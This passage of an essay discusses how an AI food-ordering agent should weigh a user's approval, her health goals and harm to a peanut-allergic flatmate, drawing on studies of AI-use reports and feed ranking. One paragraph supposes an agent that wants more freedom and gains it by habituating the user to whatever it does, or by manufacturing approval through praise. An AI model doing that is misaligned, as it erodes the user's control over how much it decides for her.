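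Developers could at least make her approval harder to manufacture. They could record what she wanted before she started using the agent, and ask for her opinion during a period when it offered no praise or encouragement. They could also show her the whole record instead of asking about one dinner at a time. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) suggests that this could make a difference. It describes a study in which people saw a report on how they had used AI. Many were surprised and resolved to cut back on some uses. Of 52 participants, seven wanted to use AI more and six planned no change. These were only intentions, though, and people may not follow through on them.

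Her approval also can't show whether she is healthier. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock (2026) warns that an immediate feeling of greater agency may not lead to material effects or lasting abilities. If she cares about her blood pressure, the agent should suggest that she measure it. Her opinion is much better evidence when her goal is to enjoy dinner.

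Her approval afterwards is therefore most useful for judging particular dinners, especially when the agent has not tried to influence her view of them. It can reveal good reasons and honest mistakes that the agent would otherwise miss. It is a weak basis for letting the agent take over more of her decisions, because an agent that wanted more freedom could gain it by getting her used to whatever it did. She could instead decide in advance how much leeway to give it, as dialysis patients did with the people who might have to decide for them.

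### When the dinner is for other people too

Even when what the woman says matches what she orders, the agent should sometimes choose something else. Suppose she loves chicken satay, considers it healthy and often orders it, but tonight she is sharing dinner with a flatmate who is allergic to peanuts. Better evidence about what she wants wouldn't change what the agent should do. It should choose another dish, even if she has forgotten about the allergy, because an assistant's role includes not harming other people on its user's behalf.

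Avoiding harm doesn't always require the user to give up much. In a variation on their third feed, Milli and colleagues still ranked tweets by people's ratings, but when someone wanted two tweets equally, they favoured the one without hostility towards the other political side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side, and users rated the tweets they were shown just as highly. The ordering agent could do the same by avoiding peanuts whenever another dish would please her just as much.

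A rule that puts other people ahead of small differences in preference can also work in a real feed. In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers ranked social media posts by predicted engagement, by date, or by a rule that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who posted unusually often. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third method reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform.

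The agent won't always find a harmless option that its user likes as much as the harmful one. If satay is her favourite and everything else on the menu is dull, avoiding it because of her flatmate's peanut allergy will give her a worse dinner. The right choice is easy in that case, but neither her stated values nor her past orders show how much of her enjoyment the agent should give up for someone else's safety.
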